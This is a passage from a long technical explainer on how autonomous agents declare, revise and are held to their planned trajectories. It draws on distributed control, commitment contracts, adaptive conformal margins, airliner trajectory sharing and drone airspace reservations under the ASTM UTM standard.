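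The constraint may be stricter than necessary. In Dunbar and Murray's simulations, the vehicles converged well with slower updates than the theory requires, and even without the constraint. The constraint limits changes that the planner chooses to make, but the theory assumes synchronised updates and a perfect model of each vehicle, so it does not cover the delayed message or the pushchair.

*Distributed non-cooperative MPC with neighbor-to-neighbor communication* (Farina and Scattolini, 2011) presents a method that stops the small changes from adding up, because a subsystem never rewrites the reference path it has announced. At each step the subsystem only adds one new point at the far end, and it guarantees that its actual path will stay within a fixed region around the reference. Its neighbours treat the remaining uncertainty as a bounded disturbance and plan with enough margin to absorb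 it. If the robot worked this way and planned 45 seconds ahead, its announced position for second 45 would be final at second 0.

The margins make the controllers cautious. In Farina and Scattolini's example with two linked subsystems, the planned control signal for one of them reached its limit at the start, while the signal applied was well below the real limit. Overall performance was still close to that of a single central controller. The gap between announced and actual paths matters more at a busy junction, where a wide region leaves less room for other vehicles. *A Consistency Constraint-Based Approach to Coupled State Constraints* (Wiltz, Chen and Dimarogonas, 2022) keeps the guaranteed region but lets vehicles improve their reference paths as they go.

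Newer work replaces the region around a path with a "contract", which *Distributed Model Predictive Control with Connectivity-based Contracts* (2026) defines as the set of places where an agent's predicted position may lie at a given step. In *Anytime Plug-and-Play Control with Contract-Based Distributed MPC*, by Bodmer, Saccani and colleagues (2026), vehicles exchange predicted paths once per step and divide the space between neighbours into cells that do not overlap. A vehicle can replan freely inside its cell, so it has more freedom where the track is empty. Limits on how far it can travel in each step also protect it from vehicles it has not yet met, which lets vehicles join or leave without asking permission. Bodmer and colleagues tested the method with six to eight small race cars driving in opposite directions on a figure-eight track.

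### Withdrawing for a price

A robot may need to abandon its plan altogether, which a rule permitting only small changes would not allow. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, describes what can happen to a commitment between two agents. Each commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result. In the example, the robot (the debtor) promises the van (the creditor) that it will enter between seconds 40 and 50 if the light stays green.

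- The robot *creates* the commitment by making the declaration binding.
- It becomes *detached*, or unconditional, when the condition is met.
- The robot *discharges* it by entering in the window.
- The robot can *cancel* it, or the van can *release* the robot from it.
- The robot can *delegate* it to another robot, though in Singh's own work the original debtor remains ultimately responsible.
- The van can *assign* its claim to another vehicle.

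In *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, whether an agent has met a commitment depends on what happens in the world, not on what the agent believes. If the robot wrongly concludes that the junction is closed, Cohen and Levesque's rule lets it drop the intention, but the van's claim stands until one of them cancels or releases it. By contrast, Singh recounts that the "least-commitment" planners of the 1970s kept as many options open as they could for as long as possible, which is convenient for the robot but unhelpful to the van.

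*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) gives three reasons why listing in advance every event that excuses a cancellation often fails: the parties may not foresee all the events, the number of combinations grows too fast, and a party can lie about an event that only it can see. In the paper's levelled commitment contracts, either party can withdraw at any time, for any reason, by paying the other a price agreed beforehand, so neither the robot nor the van would have to prove that there was a pushchair.

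Their main example applies to a shop that wants the robot to carry a parcel. The shop will later find another carrier at a price between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely, so it expects to pay 50. The robot will later find another job worth between 0 and 110, again with every value equally likely, so it expects to earn 55. The shop would accept a contract that neither can leave only at a price below 50, and the robot only at a price above 55, so no price suits both.

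Suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, and the shop can withdraw by paying 30 and the robot by paying 20. The robot has to decide first, and each knows only its own alternative. If the robot stays in, the shop withdraws when it finds a carrier for less than 22.5, which happens 22.5% of the time. The shop's average cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the robot's average income rises from 55 to about 61.7.

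The robot's decision is more complicated than the shop's. Withdrawing costs it 20, so it would gain by switching to any job worth more than 72.5. But if it waits, the shop may withdraw first, which would free the robot and pay it 30. The robot therefore withdraws only for a job worth more than about 87. Sandholm and Lesser call this strategic breach, and it can keep a contract in force when both sides would be better off without it. Suppose the robot is offered 80 and the shop could find another carrier for 50. If the robot withdrew, it would have 60 instead of 52.5, and the shop would pay 30 in total instead of 52.5. But the robot doesn't know the shop's alternative, so it stays in the contract, and the shop doesn't withdraw either because it would then pay 80 in total.

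Sandholm and Lesser prove that both sides can gain from levelled contracts despite such cases. If the possible outside offers have limits, a levelled contract is never worse than a fully binding one, because the parties can set the withdrawal prices so high that nobody withdraws.

Their analysis uses constant prices, but they recommend prices that rise over time to prevent endless cycles of withdrawing and signing up again. At a junction, rising prices also reward early notice. Suppose the van loses 1 if the robot withdraws 30 seconds ahead, 6 at 10 seconds and 25 at 2 seconds, and the robot pays these amounts out of its deposit. A robot that gains 8 from another route would withdraw at 10 seconds but not at 2, which is best for the two together. Failing to appear without notice must cost more than withdrawing at the last moment, or the robot has no reason to give notice.

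### Adjusting the margin as conditions drift

Disturbances and new information can become more common without any change in the robot's software, for instance when the weather turns. Margins set from old errors will then be too narrow. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the margin after every outcome. (The margin itself can come from split conformal prediction, as before.) The robot aims for a miss rate α but reads its margin from the file of past errors at a working rate α*ₜ*, which it updates by

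$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where err*ₜ* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.02, each success raises the working rate by 0.002, which slightly narrows later windows. Each miss lowers it by 0.018 and widens them. Here is a short invented run, using a fixed file of 99 past errors:

| Crossing | Working rate α*ₜ* | Rank in the file | Margin (seconds) | Actual error (seconds) | Result |
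|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90 | 4.7 | 2.1 | Inside |
| 2 | 0.102 | 90 | 4.7 | 3.8 | Inside |
| 3 | 0.104 | 90 | 4.7 | 6.0 | Miss |
| 4 | 0.086 | 92 | 5.1 | 5.5 | Miss |
| 5 | 0.068 | 94 | 5.8 | 5.2 | Inside |
| 6 | 0.070 | 93 | 5.4 | | |

The robot declares 90% throughout. By the fifth crossing its window is wide enough to include an error that the original margin would have missed.

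Gibbs and Candès prove that after *N* declarations, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{N\gamma}.$$

In this example, that is 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 crossings. The proof assumes nothing about the source of the errors, so it holds even if vans react to the declarations. In the experiments described earlier, such reactions caused a single calibration to fail.

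However, the guarantee covers only the average, and the method reaches that average partly by using extreme windows. Six misses in a row would push the working rate below zero, and the robot would then declare an infinitely wide window. An operator should therefore also check the interval score.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. On all of them, coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range that chance would produce around 90%. A fixed margin failed badly on some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They used a step size of γ = 0.005. A larger step adapts faster but makes the windows swing between too wide and too narrow. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a variant that runs several step sizes side by side and gives more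 weight to those that have recently worked best.

Lead time slows the correction. Suppose the robot declares every 5 seconds where it will be 45 seconds later. It makes nine declarations before it learns the outcome of the first. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that this kind of delay splits the update into separate sequences. Here there are nine, and each uses only one outcome in nine. The bound becomes nine times as wide, or about 41 percentage points after 1,000 declarations.

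Late feedback is more useful when conditions last longer. A robot can learn from a miss 45 seconds ago if rain caused it, because the rain is probably still falling, but a gust of wind will have passed. El Halabi and Brandt compared the feedback delay with the time over which simulated errors stayed correlated. When the delay was much shorter than this correlation time, large steps improved the interval score, although coverage fell to between 83% and 86% in the most persistent case. When the delay was about as long as the correlation time or longer, small steps generally worked best. After a sudden shift, longer delays worsened the temporary loss of coverage.

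### Scoring every version

A robot that keeps revising its declaration will nearly always be right in the end. Suppose it enters at second 58 after sending these four versions, all at 90%:

| Version | Sent at second | Window | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 to 50 | 170 |
| 2 | 28 | 45 to 57 | 32 |
| 3 | 49 | 55 to 65 | 10 |
| 4 | 57 | 57.5 to 58.5 | 1 |

An auditor who grades only the final version gives the robot 1 point, which is nearly perfect. Averaging the four versions gives about 53, but the robot can lower this to about 10, without helping the van, by sending another 19 accurate updates in the last second.

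A better method is to fix the lead times in advance and score the version in force at each one. If the auditor chooses 45, 30, 15 and 5 seconds before the middle of the first window, the scores are 170, 170, 32 and 32. Versions 3 and 4 came too late to affect these scores. The auditor should count back from the declared time, because using the actual entry time would move the checkpoints whenever the robot was late. A robot that has declared nothing by a checkpoint should get the score of a very wide window. Otherwise, it could avoid bad scores by declaring nothing until the end.

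The scores for different lead times should stay separate. A robot's accuracy at 5 seconds does not help a van that needs 12 seconds to change its plan. El Halabi and Brandt cite Szabadváry (2024), which likewise keeps a separate sequence of margin corrections for each lead time. All four scores come from one trip, so they are not independent observations.

Revisions also make it possible to check an agent's probabilities without outcome data. Suppose a robot declares a 90% chance of entering in a certain window, and 30 seconds later gives a new probability for the same window. The new figure may be higher or lower on any one trip, but over many such trips it should average 90%. If it averages 75%, the robot's first declarations were overconfident relative to its later ones.

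### When a new policy needs a new record

Retraining can immediately make a robot's past record an unreliable guide to its next crossing. The ranking argument behind the margins requires old and new errors to come from the same process, but a new planner may brake later or choose busier routes. If the van had learned to read this robot's "90%" as 65%, that correction may also be wrong now.

Adaptive correction alone can be slow to bring the miss rate back to its target. Suppose the new planner makes larger errors, so that the robot would have to read its old file at 2% to miss 10% of its windows. In an idealised case that Gibbs and Candès work out, it would miss about 17% at first. The excess over 10% would halve every 38 crossings with γ = 0.02, and every 151 crossings with γ = 0.005. Shortening the file helps because old errors drop out sooner. El Halabi and Brandt used the latest 250 errors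 in their main tests of sudden shifts and also tried 100.

It is safer to start a new error file whenever an update could change what the robot does or when it does it. Correcting a spelling in the robot's display doesn't require one. For other updates, an operator can run the old and new planners on stored situations. If both produce the same plans, the old errors are still relevant. However, these replays can't show how vans would have reacted to a different plan.

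A robot that restarts its record after a policy change needs only nine crossings to support a 90% window, but 99 to support a 99% window. If it crosses 50 junctions a day and gets a new policy every night, its own record can never support a claim much above 98%.

A new file for setting margins should not erase the robot's past misses. Otherwise, an operator could install a trivial update after every bad week and get the benefits of a fresh identity, the problem Friedman and Resnick studied. The misses should stay on the operator's account, labeled with the policy version, so that receivers can see how the current policy performs and how often the operator has replaced a bad one.

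An update can also arrive while a declaration is still open. If the operator installs the new planner at second 20, the robot's promise to enter between seconds 40 and 50 came from software that is no longer running. The operator should either wait until the robot has no open declarations or give each one to the new planner as a constraint. If the new planner can't meet one, the robot has to withdraw it and incur the penalty for doing so.

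## How airliners share their planned trajectories

Airlines already announce each flight's planned path hours ahead and revise it on the way. Under trajectory-based operations (TBO), the airline, the crew and the control centres along the route all work from one shared path in three dimensions and time. The *Global TBO Concept*, from the United Nations civil aviation agency ICAO, describes how this should work once everyone takes part, but current practice covers only part of it.

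The shared path is called the agreed trajectory. A flight has only one at any time, and it reflects the latest agreement between the airline and the air traffic services. It can differ from the desired trajectory, which the airline would like to fly, and from the executed trajectory, which the aircraft has flown so far.

### One flight from filing to landing

Before a hypothetical flight from Singapore to London, the airline files the path it wants, given the forecast winds and the restrictions it knows about. It can add preferences, such as waiting on the ground rather than flying a detour.

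Suppose the filed path would bring the aircraft to London when more flights are due to land than the runways can take. Air traffic services could hold it at the gate for the whole expected delay, but some of that wait will have been unnecessary if the congestion forecast proves wrong. ICAO therefore suggests taking part of the delay before take-off and leaving the rest until the forecast is more certain. The two sides agree on a path that includes this plan.

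Even after a path is agreed, the crew can fly it only once a controller has issued a clearance and the crew has accepted it. The path may conflict with other traffic, so controllers will sometimes have to turn the aircraft or change its altitude.

A flight has nine hours left when its airline receives a new wind forecast that favours a different route. The airline proposes the new route, and the affected airports and traffic planners, possibly in several countries, check how it would change their own plans. If they accept, the new route becomes the agreed trajectory.

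A change in the wind can also make an aircraft late without changing its route. ICAO then distinguishes three cases. If the aircraft is still within tolerance, nobody needs to be told. If it is outside tolerance, the others receive an update, which doesn't need their consent. If the update breaks a constraint or disrupts someone's plan, the parties have to negotiate a revision. An aircraft that will be three minutes late at a point with no set time might need only an update.

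As the flight approaches London, planners fix a time for it to pass a particular point, so that arrivals come in a steady stream. The crew can enter this time as a required time of arrival in the flight management system, the computer that plans and guides the flight. The computer then adjusts the aircraft's speed to meet it. Or a controller can watch the aircraft's progress and issue speed instructions.

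### Who may change the path

Many parties can propose a change to a planned trajectory, but who must agree to it depends on which part of the flight it affects. Controllers look for conflicts only a limited time ahead, up to what ICAO calls the conflict horizon.

| Change | Who can start it | Who must agree or be told |
|---|---|---|
| Drift beyond the tolerance | Nobody has to choose it | Affected parties receive an update |
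| New route well beyond the conflict horizon | Airline or traffic planners | The airline and the planners it affects must agree |
| Change within the conflict horizon | Airline or traffic planners | The controller separating the aircraft must also agree |
| Change that affects a controlled time | Airline or traffic planners | Whoever set the time, and whoever is steering the flight to it |
| Urgent turn to avoid another aircraft | Controller | The crew at once, the others afterwards |

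A change to a distant point in the planned trajectory can affect how the aircraft flies now. ICAO gives the example of a required time of arrival 30 minutes ahead, which will probably change the aircraft's current speed. The controller handling the flight therefore has to know about the change.

Separation takes priority over every other aim, but ICAO leaves much of the remaining procedure open. The parties still have to agree on deadlines for negotiation and on who makes the final decision when their proposals conflict.

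### What the aircraft sends down

An aircraft's computer can send its prediction of the flight to the ground in a message called the extended projected profile. *Understanding Extended Projected Profile (EPP) Trajectory Error Using a Medium-Fidelity Aircraft Simulation*, a NASA study by Guerreiro and Underwood, describes the profile as a list of up to 128 points along the route. Each point must have a latitude and longitude, and can also have an altitude, a time and any constraints that apply there. A control centre can request the profile once, at regular intervals or whenever a specified event occurs.

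This is an intent declaration without a coverage level. The message contains no estimate of the prediction's error, which a ground system would need to decide whether to use the aircraft's prediction or compute its own. It also omits the wind forecast used in the prediction, so the receiver can't easily estimate the error itself.

Aircraft can also report their estimated earliest and latest arrival times at a point. NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, evaluated these ranges for arrivals at Heathrow and Gatwick. Its *Digital skies advancing air traffic control with ADS-C technology* (2023) suggests using them to choose a speed for each aircraft that absorbs its delay while it is still cruising. For that purpose, the range shows how far planners can shift the arrival, not when the aircraft would have a 90% or 95% chance of arriving if nobody shifted it.

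### Tolerances and accuracy

Aviation attaches coverage levels to position. On a route with the navigation specification RNP 1, an aircraft must stay within one nautical mile of its intended path for at least 95% of its flight time, and its equipment must warn the crew if it can't maintain that performance. Because the 95% is a share of time, an aircraft could spend three consecutive minutes of a one-hour flight outside the limit and still meet the requirement.

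The navigation standard limits the error in an estimated arrival time to 1% of the remaining flight time or 10 seconds, whichever is greater. The limit is 72 seconds two hours before arrival and 10 seconds a quarter of an hour before. ICAO's example of a controlled time uses a tolerance of 30 seconds either way, but gives no coverage level, which a planner would need to know whether aircraft may miss it one time in twenty or one time in a thousand.

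Guerreiro and Underwood measured in simulation how prediction errors change with lead time. They ran 39 flights on three routes across the United States and compared the profiles, sent every minute, with the paths the simulated aircraft then flew. When the wind forecast was right, the predicted times were within 30 seconds of the actual times for points up to two hours ahead. Most altitudes were within 10 feet and most sideways errors were below 50 feet, but errors were around 200 feet at wide turns and at the start of the descent.

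Wrong wind forecasts made the times much less reliable at long range, because the delay builds up over the flight. An aircraft that expects to cover the ground at 450 knots, but meets 10 knots more headwind than forecast, will be about 20 seconds late after a planned 15 minutes, 80 seconds after an hour and 2 minutes 45 seconds after two hours. The error in the simulations also grew almost in proportion to lead time at long range.

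Below about 83 minutes, the simulated computer began to correct itself by blending the wind it measured into its forecast for about the next 700 nautical miles. Some error remained in the descent, where the software no longer recalculated the path. When the forecast was wrong only about wind strength, aircraft passed points in the descent up to 15 seconds late or 25 seconds early.

Giving an aircraft a required time of arrival at one point made its predicted time there more accurate, but could make its predictions for other points less accurate. In one run with a stronger headwind than forecast, the aircraft had accelerated from Mach 0.787 to Mach 0.843 by just before the controlled point, and it arrived within the 30-second tolerance. The predicted times at other points could be less accurate than on the same flight without a required time, because the aircraft kept changing speed to meet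 it. The aircraft's computer also recalculated the full path less often, so successive messages could repeat an old prediction.

These figures depend on the simulated computer, and real computers differ. Flight trials have collected far more data, but their public summaries contain little detail about accuracy. In a European trial called DIGITS, 91 Airbus aircraft sent profiles during normal commercial flights. CORDIS, the European Union's service for research results, reports about 20,000 flights by September 2020 and calls the data "stable". NATS's *Initial Trajectory Sharing* describes the predicted waypoint times as promising and calls for a wider assessment. A later NATS evaluation of arrival ranges found "high accuracy and stability". None of these accounts gives errors in seconds at one hour, 30 minutes or 10 minutes ahead, so they can't confirm the simulated results or support a stated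 coverage level.

### Why air and ground disagree

The aircraft and the control centre often predict different paths for the same flight because they use different information. The onboard computer has the aircraft's weight and planned speeds. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's air traffic research programme, ground tools have usually relied on standard values for each aircraft type. The control centre, however, has information about local restrictions and handovers between centres that the onboard computer may lack.

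Spoken instructions cause a more serious mismatch. Suppose a controller tells the crew to turn to a heading of 090 degrees to pass behind another aircraft. The crew dials in the heading and the aircraft turns, but the flight management system may still hold the original route. Its profile then describes a path the aircraft has left. If the controller doesn't enter the instruction into the ground system either, the ground system's prediction is also wrong.

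ICAO calls a clearance open if it gives no point at which the aircraft will rejoin its route. "Fly directly to this waypoint, then continue as planned" is a closed clearance, so the computers on the aircraft and on the ground can both work out the rest of the path. ICAO prefers closed clearances but accepts that they are not always possible. For example, a pilot going around a thunderstorm may not know when it will be safe to turn back.

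The profile includes the aircraft's guidance mode, so a receiver can check whether the computer is steering by the path it has sent. The junction robot's declarations should likewise state whether its planner is in control, because a robot under remote control could accurately broadcast its planner's route and then go somewhere else.

Controllers have several ways to deal with disagreements:

- They can display the aircraft's path beside their own system's version. During DIGITS, software at the Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-west Europe, compared the two automatically. Aviation Today describes a warning that appears when a downlinked profile indicates a change to the flight plan.
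- They can send a closed clearance as a data message, which the crew can load straight into the flight management system. Both computers then hold the same instruction, and nobody has to retype it.
- They can use parts of the aircraft's data to improve their own predictions. NATS found that adding the aircraft's actual mass made predictions significantly more accurate. In a related test, downlinked data reduced missed alerts in a tool that looks for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead.

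Planners may be tempted to leave smaller gaps between aircraft when they can predict trajectories better. Scheffers (2024), in *Effects of increased trajectory predictability by ATS datalink on ATM operations*, simulated 64 combinations of traffic density, separation buffer and altitude error in lower airspace. Smaller buffers saved fuel and time but increased the risk of conflicts. Scheffers assumed that every aircraft could share its path, which will not be true for many years.

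### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

Europe has moved furthest towards routine use. The Maastricht centre has used the newer data link, including the extended projected profile, in normal operations since 30 May 2022. A follow-on project to DIGITS had gathered data from more than 60,000 flights by mid-2023, according to CORDIS's *ADS-C ENables and Supports Improved ATM Operations*. The project also tested a common service that collects each report once and passes it to several control centres, which saves radio capacity.

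EU rules will require aircraft to be able to share their planned trajectories with the ground if they fly above about 28,500 feet and receive their first airworthiness certificate on or after 31 December 2027, according to the ATM Master Plan's *ATC22 Initial Air-Ground Trajectory Information Sharing (Airborne Domain)* (2022). Aircraft certified earlier are exempt, so controllers will handle both equipped and unequipped flights well into the 2030s.

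The supporting standards were late. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, judged the preparation phase complete in *AF6 Industrialisation and Readiness* (2024), but it had postponed publishing the airborne certification requirements until the European Commission decided whether to continue with this part of the programme. There was also no common standard for how large a mismatch between air and ground should trigger a warning, so two control centres could receive the same profile and only one might alert its controller.

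IFATCA's *Global Harmonisation in the Interaction Between ATM Stakeholders* (2025), a working paper for the international federation of controllers, predicts that states will adopt trajectory-based operations in phases because their priorities and resources differ. La Piscopia (2026), in *Keeping European skies competitive*, counts 343 completed projects in the wider European modernisation programme by early 2026. Trajectory sharing is one of that programme's six parts, so the total gives little indication of how many aircraft and control centres exchange profiles.

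### Where the precedent stops

Airliners show that agents can share long, detailed plans and keep revising them, but they do so under a central authority. When two aircraft's paths conflict, a controller can order one to turn, and neither crew has to judge whether to believe the other's announcement. The robot and the van at the junction have no controller to decide which goes first.

The equipment is also unusually uniform, because manufacturers build it to common standards and regulators certify it before airlines use it. Even so, the aircraft's predictions disagree with those made on the ground. Predictions from robots built by different makers, with planners that change every month, would probably disagree more often and in less familiar ways.

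An airline also has little to gain from falsifying a profile. The message comes from the computer that normally guides the aircraft, and controllers can compare it with the aircraft's movements. ICAO expects flights that don't take part to need wider margins and miss some of the efficiency gains, which gives airlines a reason to share. Airlines compete for convenient routes and landing times, but a false path would not oblige a controller to give way, whereas the robot may get across sooner simply because the van relies on its declaration.

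The accuracy of airliners' profiles is therefore weak evidence about what agents will declare when they can gain by exaggerating. Small drones are a closer comparison in one respect, because many fly without a controller directing them. Their operators usually declare volumes of airspace instead of a single path.

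## How drones declare the airspace they will use

A delivery drone usually has no air traffic controller to keep it away from rival companies' drones. Instead, its operator can declare in advance which blocks of air the drone will occupy and when, so that other operators can plan around them. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually known as F3548-21, sets the rules for these declarations. It is the fullest working example of intent envelopes shared between separate owners, and delivery companies in Texas use it every day.

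Each operator works through a service supplier, a software system that files plans and checks them against other plans. The suppliers share a directory that records roughly where each plan lies and which supplier manages it. A supplier with a new plan looks up nearby plans in the directory and requests their details from the suppliers that manage them.

The standard deals mostly with planning before take-off. Other systems are responsible for avoiding collisions at the last moment and for avoiding aircraft that don't take part.

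### Blocks of air with entry and exit times

The standard calls a declaration an operational intent. It consists of one or more blocks of airspace. Each block has a start time, which is the earliest the drone may enter, and an end time, which is the latest it may leave.

Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second along a straight stretch of 1,200 metres, which its operator splits into two blocks. The operator adds 10 seconds at each end, in case of wind or a late departure:

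| Block | Planned time inside | Declared time |
|---|---|---|
| First 600 metres | 12:01:00 to 12:01:40 | 12:00:50 to 12:01:50 |
| Next 600 metres | 12:01:40 to 12:02:20 | 12:01:30 to 12:02:30 |

The declared times overlap by 20 seconds, so the drone is still inside one of its blocks if it runs a few seconds early or late. Another drone can use the first block from 12:01:51. Two operational intents conflict if a block from one touches a block from the other while both are in force.

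An operator that doesn't know the drone's path in advance, as in a roof inspection, can declare one large block of airspace for the whole flight.

A block, unlike an airliner's profile, already allows for error, so only the drone's own supplier needs to know how accurately the drone flies. ASTM points out that if suppliers shared paths without this allowance, every supplier would need detailed knowledge of every drone. Suppliers that couldn't maintain that knowledge would probably treat all drones like the least accurate ones.

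### How large a block has to be

An operator can size the blocks from the drone's total system error, which combines three errors:

- Path definition error is the gap between the path the operator wants and the path in the drone's computer.
- Flight technical error is the gap between the path in the computer and the drone's position according to its own instruments.
- Navigation system error is the gap between that position and the drone's true position.

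Suppose the sideways errors have standard deviations of 1, 6 and 3 metres. If they are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 36 + 9), or about 6.8 metres. If they are also normally distributed, a buffer of 13.3 metres on each side of the path contains the drone 95% of the time. The operator needs similar buffers for height and time. All of these buffers can vary along the route, since a drone may hold its position better when hovering than when cruising fast.

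The standard requires the drone's actual position to be inside its active operational intent "at least 95 percent of total flight time", as quoted by Xue, Kuo and colleagues in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*.

Compliance is measured as the share of flight time a drone spends inside its declared blocks, as in airliners' navigation standards. A drone flying at 15 metres per second for 20 minutes could therefore cover 900 metres, or 5% of its route, outside its blocks and still comply.

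### Filing a plan

Two suppliers might file overlapping plans at almost the same moment, each unaware of the other. Version numbers prevent this. Each plan has a number that changes whenever its supplier modifies it, and a supplier filing a new plan must show the directory that it has the current numbers for all nearby plans. If another supplier filed or changed a nearby plan a second earlier, the directory refuses the new filing until the supplier submitting it has fetched the update and checked again. The van that never received the robot's revised crossing time had no such directory to alert it to the newer version.

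Regulators decide which flights have priority. An operator must plan around any flight with higher priority, such as a medical delivery. The regulator may allow flights of equal priority to overlap, for instance where hobbyists can see and avoid each other's drones. Otherwise, the flight planned first keeps its airspace, and later ones must plan around it.

This rule settles conflicts without negotiation, but it rewards operators for filing early and claiming more airspace than they need. Unenforced announcements create the same temptation to overclaim. An operator could reserve a whole suburb for an afternoon, and its drones would conform 100% of the time while the reservation kept everyone else out. The standard's stated intention is for blocks to be no larger than safety requires, but it does not require fair access and only has suppliers log information that could inform later rules.

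### When a drone leaves its blocks

Every operational intent is in one of five states:

| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The supplier has checked the plan against others and shared it | Activated, Nonconforming, Contingent, Ended |
| Activated | The operator has started the operation inside the declared blocks | Nonconforming, Contingent, Ended |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its blocks, or the operator tried to start early, late or in the wrong place | Activated, Contingent, Ended |
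| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to the plan | Ended |
| Ended | The drone no longer needs the airspace | None |

A supplier that monitors conformance compares the drone's position reports with its blocks. If the reports stop for too long, the supplier treats the drone as nonconforming, so an operator can't hide that the drone has left its blocks by stopping the reports.

If a gust pushes a drone out of its corridor towards another company's route, the drone's supplier changes the state from Activated to Nonconforming and adds an extra block that covers where the drone is likely to fly until it gets back. This block may overlap the other company's plan. The other company's supplier receives a notification, can ask for the drone's live position, and decides with its operator whether to move. When the drone is back in its corridor, its supplier deletes the extra block and the state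 returns to Activated.

Now suppose the gust also damages a motor and the drone can't get back. When the operator reports the failure or a time limit runs out, the state becomes Contingent. The supplier deletes all the original blocks, because the drone will not use them again, and replaces them with blocks that cover where it may go. If the drone is following a known emergency route, the new blocks can be fairly small. If the operator has lost control of it, the supplier may have to mark everywhere the remaining battery could take it. The only state that can follow Contingent is Ended.

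ASTM notes that these extra blocks do not strictly represent intent, since no operator intends to lose control of a drone. They are predictions sent through the same channel as intentions. Receivers can tell from the state whether they are getting an intention or a prediction, which they could not tell from a bare "I will cross at 45 seconds" from the junction robot.

### Buffers, conformance and collision risk

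*Evaluation of UTM Strategic Deconfliction Through End-to-End Simulation* (Egorov, Evans and colleagues, 2021) simulated about 18 million hours of drone flight to work out how large the buffers have to be. In each run, nine drones flew out and back at the same height over an area 3 kilometres square. Software delayed departures until no declared blocks of airspace overlapped. The drones then flew with random errors in speed and heading.

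The table gives the buffer needed on each side of the path. The number of parallel corridors that would fit across a strip one kilometre wide is calculated from these buffers.

| Required conformance | Buffer without noise | Corridors per kilometre | Buffer with the most noise | Corridors per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23.6 m | 21 | 92.0 m | 5 |
| 95% | 41.3 m | 12 | 145.6 m | 3 |
| 99% | 81.0 m | 6 | 274.4 m | 1 |

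The noisiest case is extreme because the standard deviation of its speed errors equals the drones' cruising speed of 15 metres per second. Heading errors mattered more than speed errors. At 95% conformance, the largest heading errors alone required a buffer of 91.7 metres, compared with 47.9 metres for the largest speed errors alone.

Raising conformance from 90% to 99% made the buffers about three times as wide. If sideways errors followed a normal distribution, a factor of 1.6 would have been enough. Large deviations therefore seem more common than a normal distribution implies, although some may be timing errors. An operator that measures its drones' typical error and applies the multiplier for a normal distribution could declare blocks of airspace that are too small.

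Egorov and colleagues also compared how often drones came dangerously close with and without declared blocks. The next table covers drones that stayed inside their blocks at least 95% of the time. It shows how much of the original risk remained:

| Horizontal buffer | No time buffer | 15-second time buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| 100 m | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 300 m | 1.0% | 0.029% |
| 600 m | 1.1% | 0.0054% |

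All these drones met the same conformance requirement, but the remaining risk differed by a factor of more than 500, partly because drones with larger blocks conformed more than 95% of the time. Larger blocks also reduce risk directly. Two drones with 600-metre buffers plan to fly at least 1,200 metres apart, so one can stray a long way without meeting the other. Egorov and colleagues conclude that a conformance rate alone is not enough to reach a safety target, and that regulators also have to consider block size.

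Xue and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by calculation. A 95% rate doesn't determine where the drone is during the other 5% of the time, so they add the assumption that its position follows a normal distribution. They then calculate the collision risk for two drones whose blocks are in force for the same 60 seconds and don't overlap. For one hour of total flight time, the results are:

| Arrangement of the blocks | Gap between them | Collisions per flight hour |
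|---|---|---|
| At an angle | None | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| At an angle | 500 feet | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Parallel, side by side | None | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Parallel, side by side | 100 feet | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

All four plans would meet the standard, since none of the blocks overlap. Yet without a gap, the parallel pair is about 66 times as dangerous as the pair at an angle, because the drones fly alongside each other the whole way. Xue and colleagues therefore propose also requiring operators to build their blocks around a known error distribution, and suppliers to keep enough distance between blocks to meet a safety target. Judging by the simulated buffers, the normal distribution may be too optimistic as a default, so it is important to check it against recorded positions, as they propose.

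### Who takes part

Evans, Egorov Nova and colleagues at Airbus and Johns Hopkins University find in *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction* that getting more operators to take part would help much more than raising the required share of flight time inside declared blocks from 95% to 99%. They simulated simple out-and-back flights and a more realistic mix over Denver, with parcel deliveries from real warehouse sites and inspections along roads and railways. When everyone took part and drones stayed inside their blocks 95% of the time, declaring blocks cut collisions by about 99% in both simulations, however busy the sky was. Raising the time inside blocks to 99% made little further difference in the simple simulation, and the team did not test it over Denver.

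When 75% of flights took part, the benefit fell by 25% in the simple case and by 41% over Denver. If there were 100 collisions a year without declarations, full participation would leave about one, and 75% participation would leave about 26 in the simple case and 42 over Denver.

Declared blocks keep two drones apart only if both operators declare. At 75% participation, both operators declare in 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of pairs, which would reduce the benefit by 44%. The Denver result is close to this estimate. The reason for the smaller loss in the simple case is less clear.

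Collisions were too rare to count reliably, so Evans and colleagues estimated them from the number of times drones came within 42.5 metres of each other. They multiplied this number by 0.176, the ratio of collisions to such encounters in runs without declared blocks. The simulations also left out weather, which can push many drones off course at once. The 99% figure is therefore stronger evidence that declared blocks greatly reduce collisions than of the exact size of the reduction. It is consistent with the safety analysis in the standard, which estimates a reduction of two to three orders of magnitude, depending mainly on participation and the rate of departures.

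### Aggregate monitoring as a calibration audit

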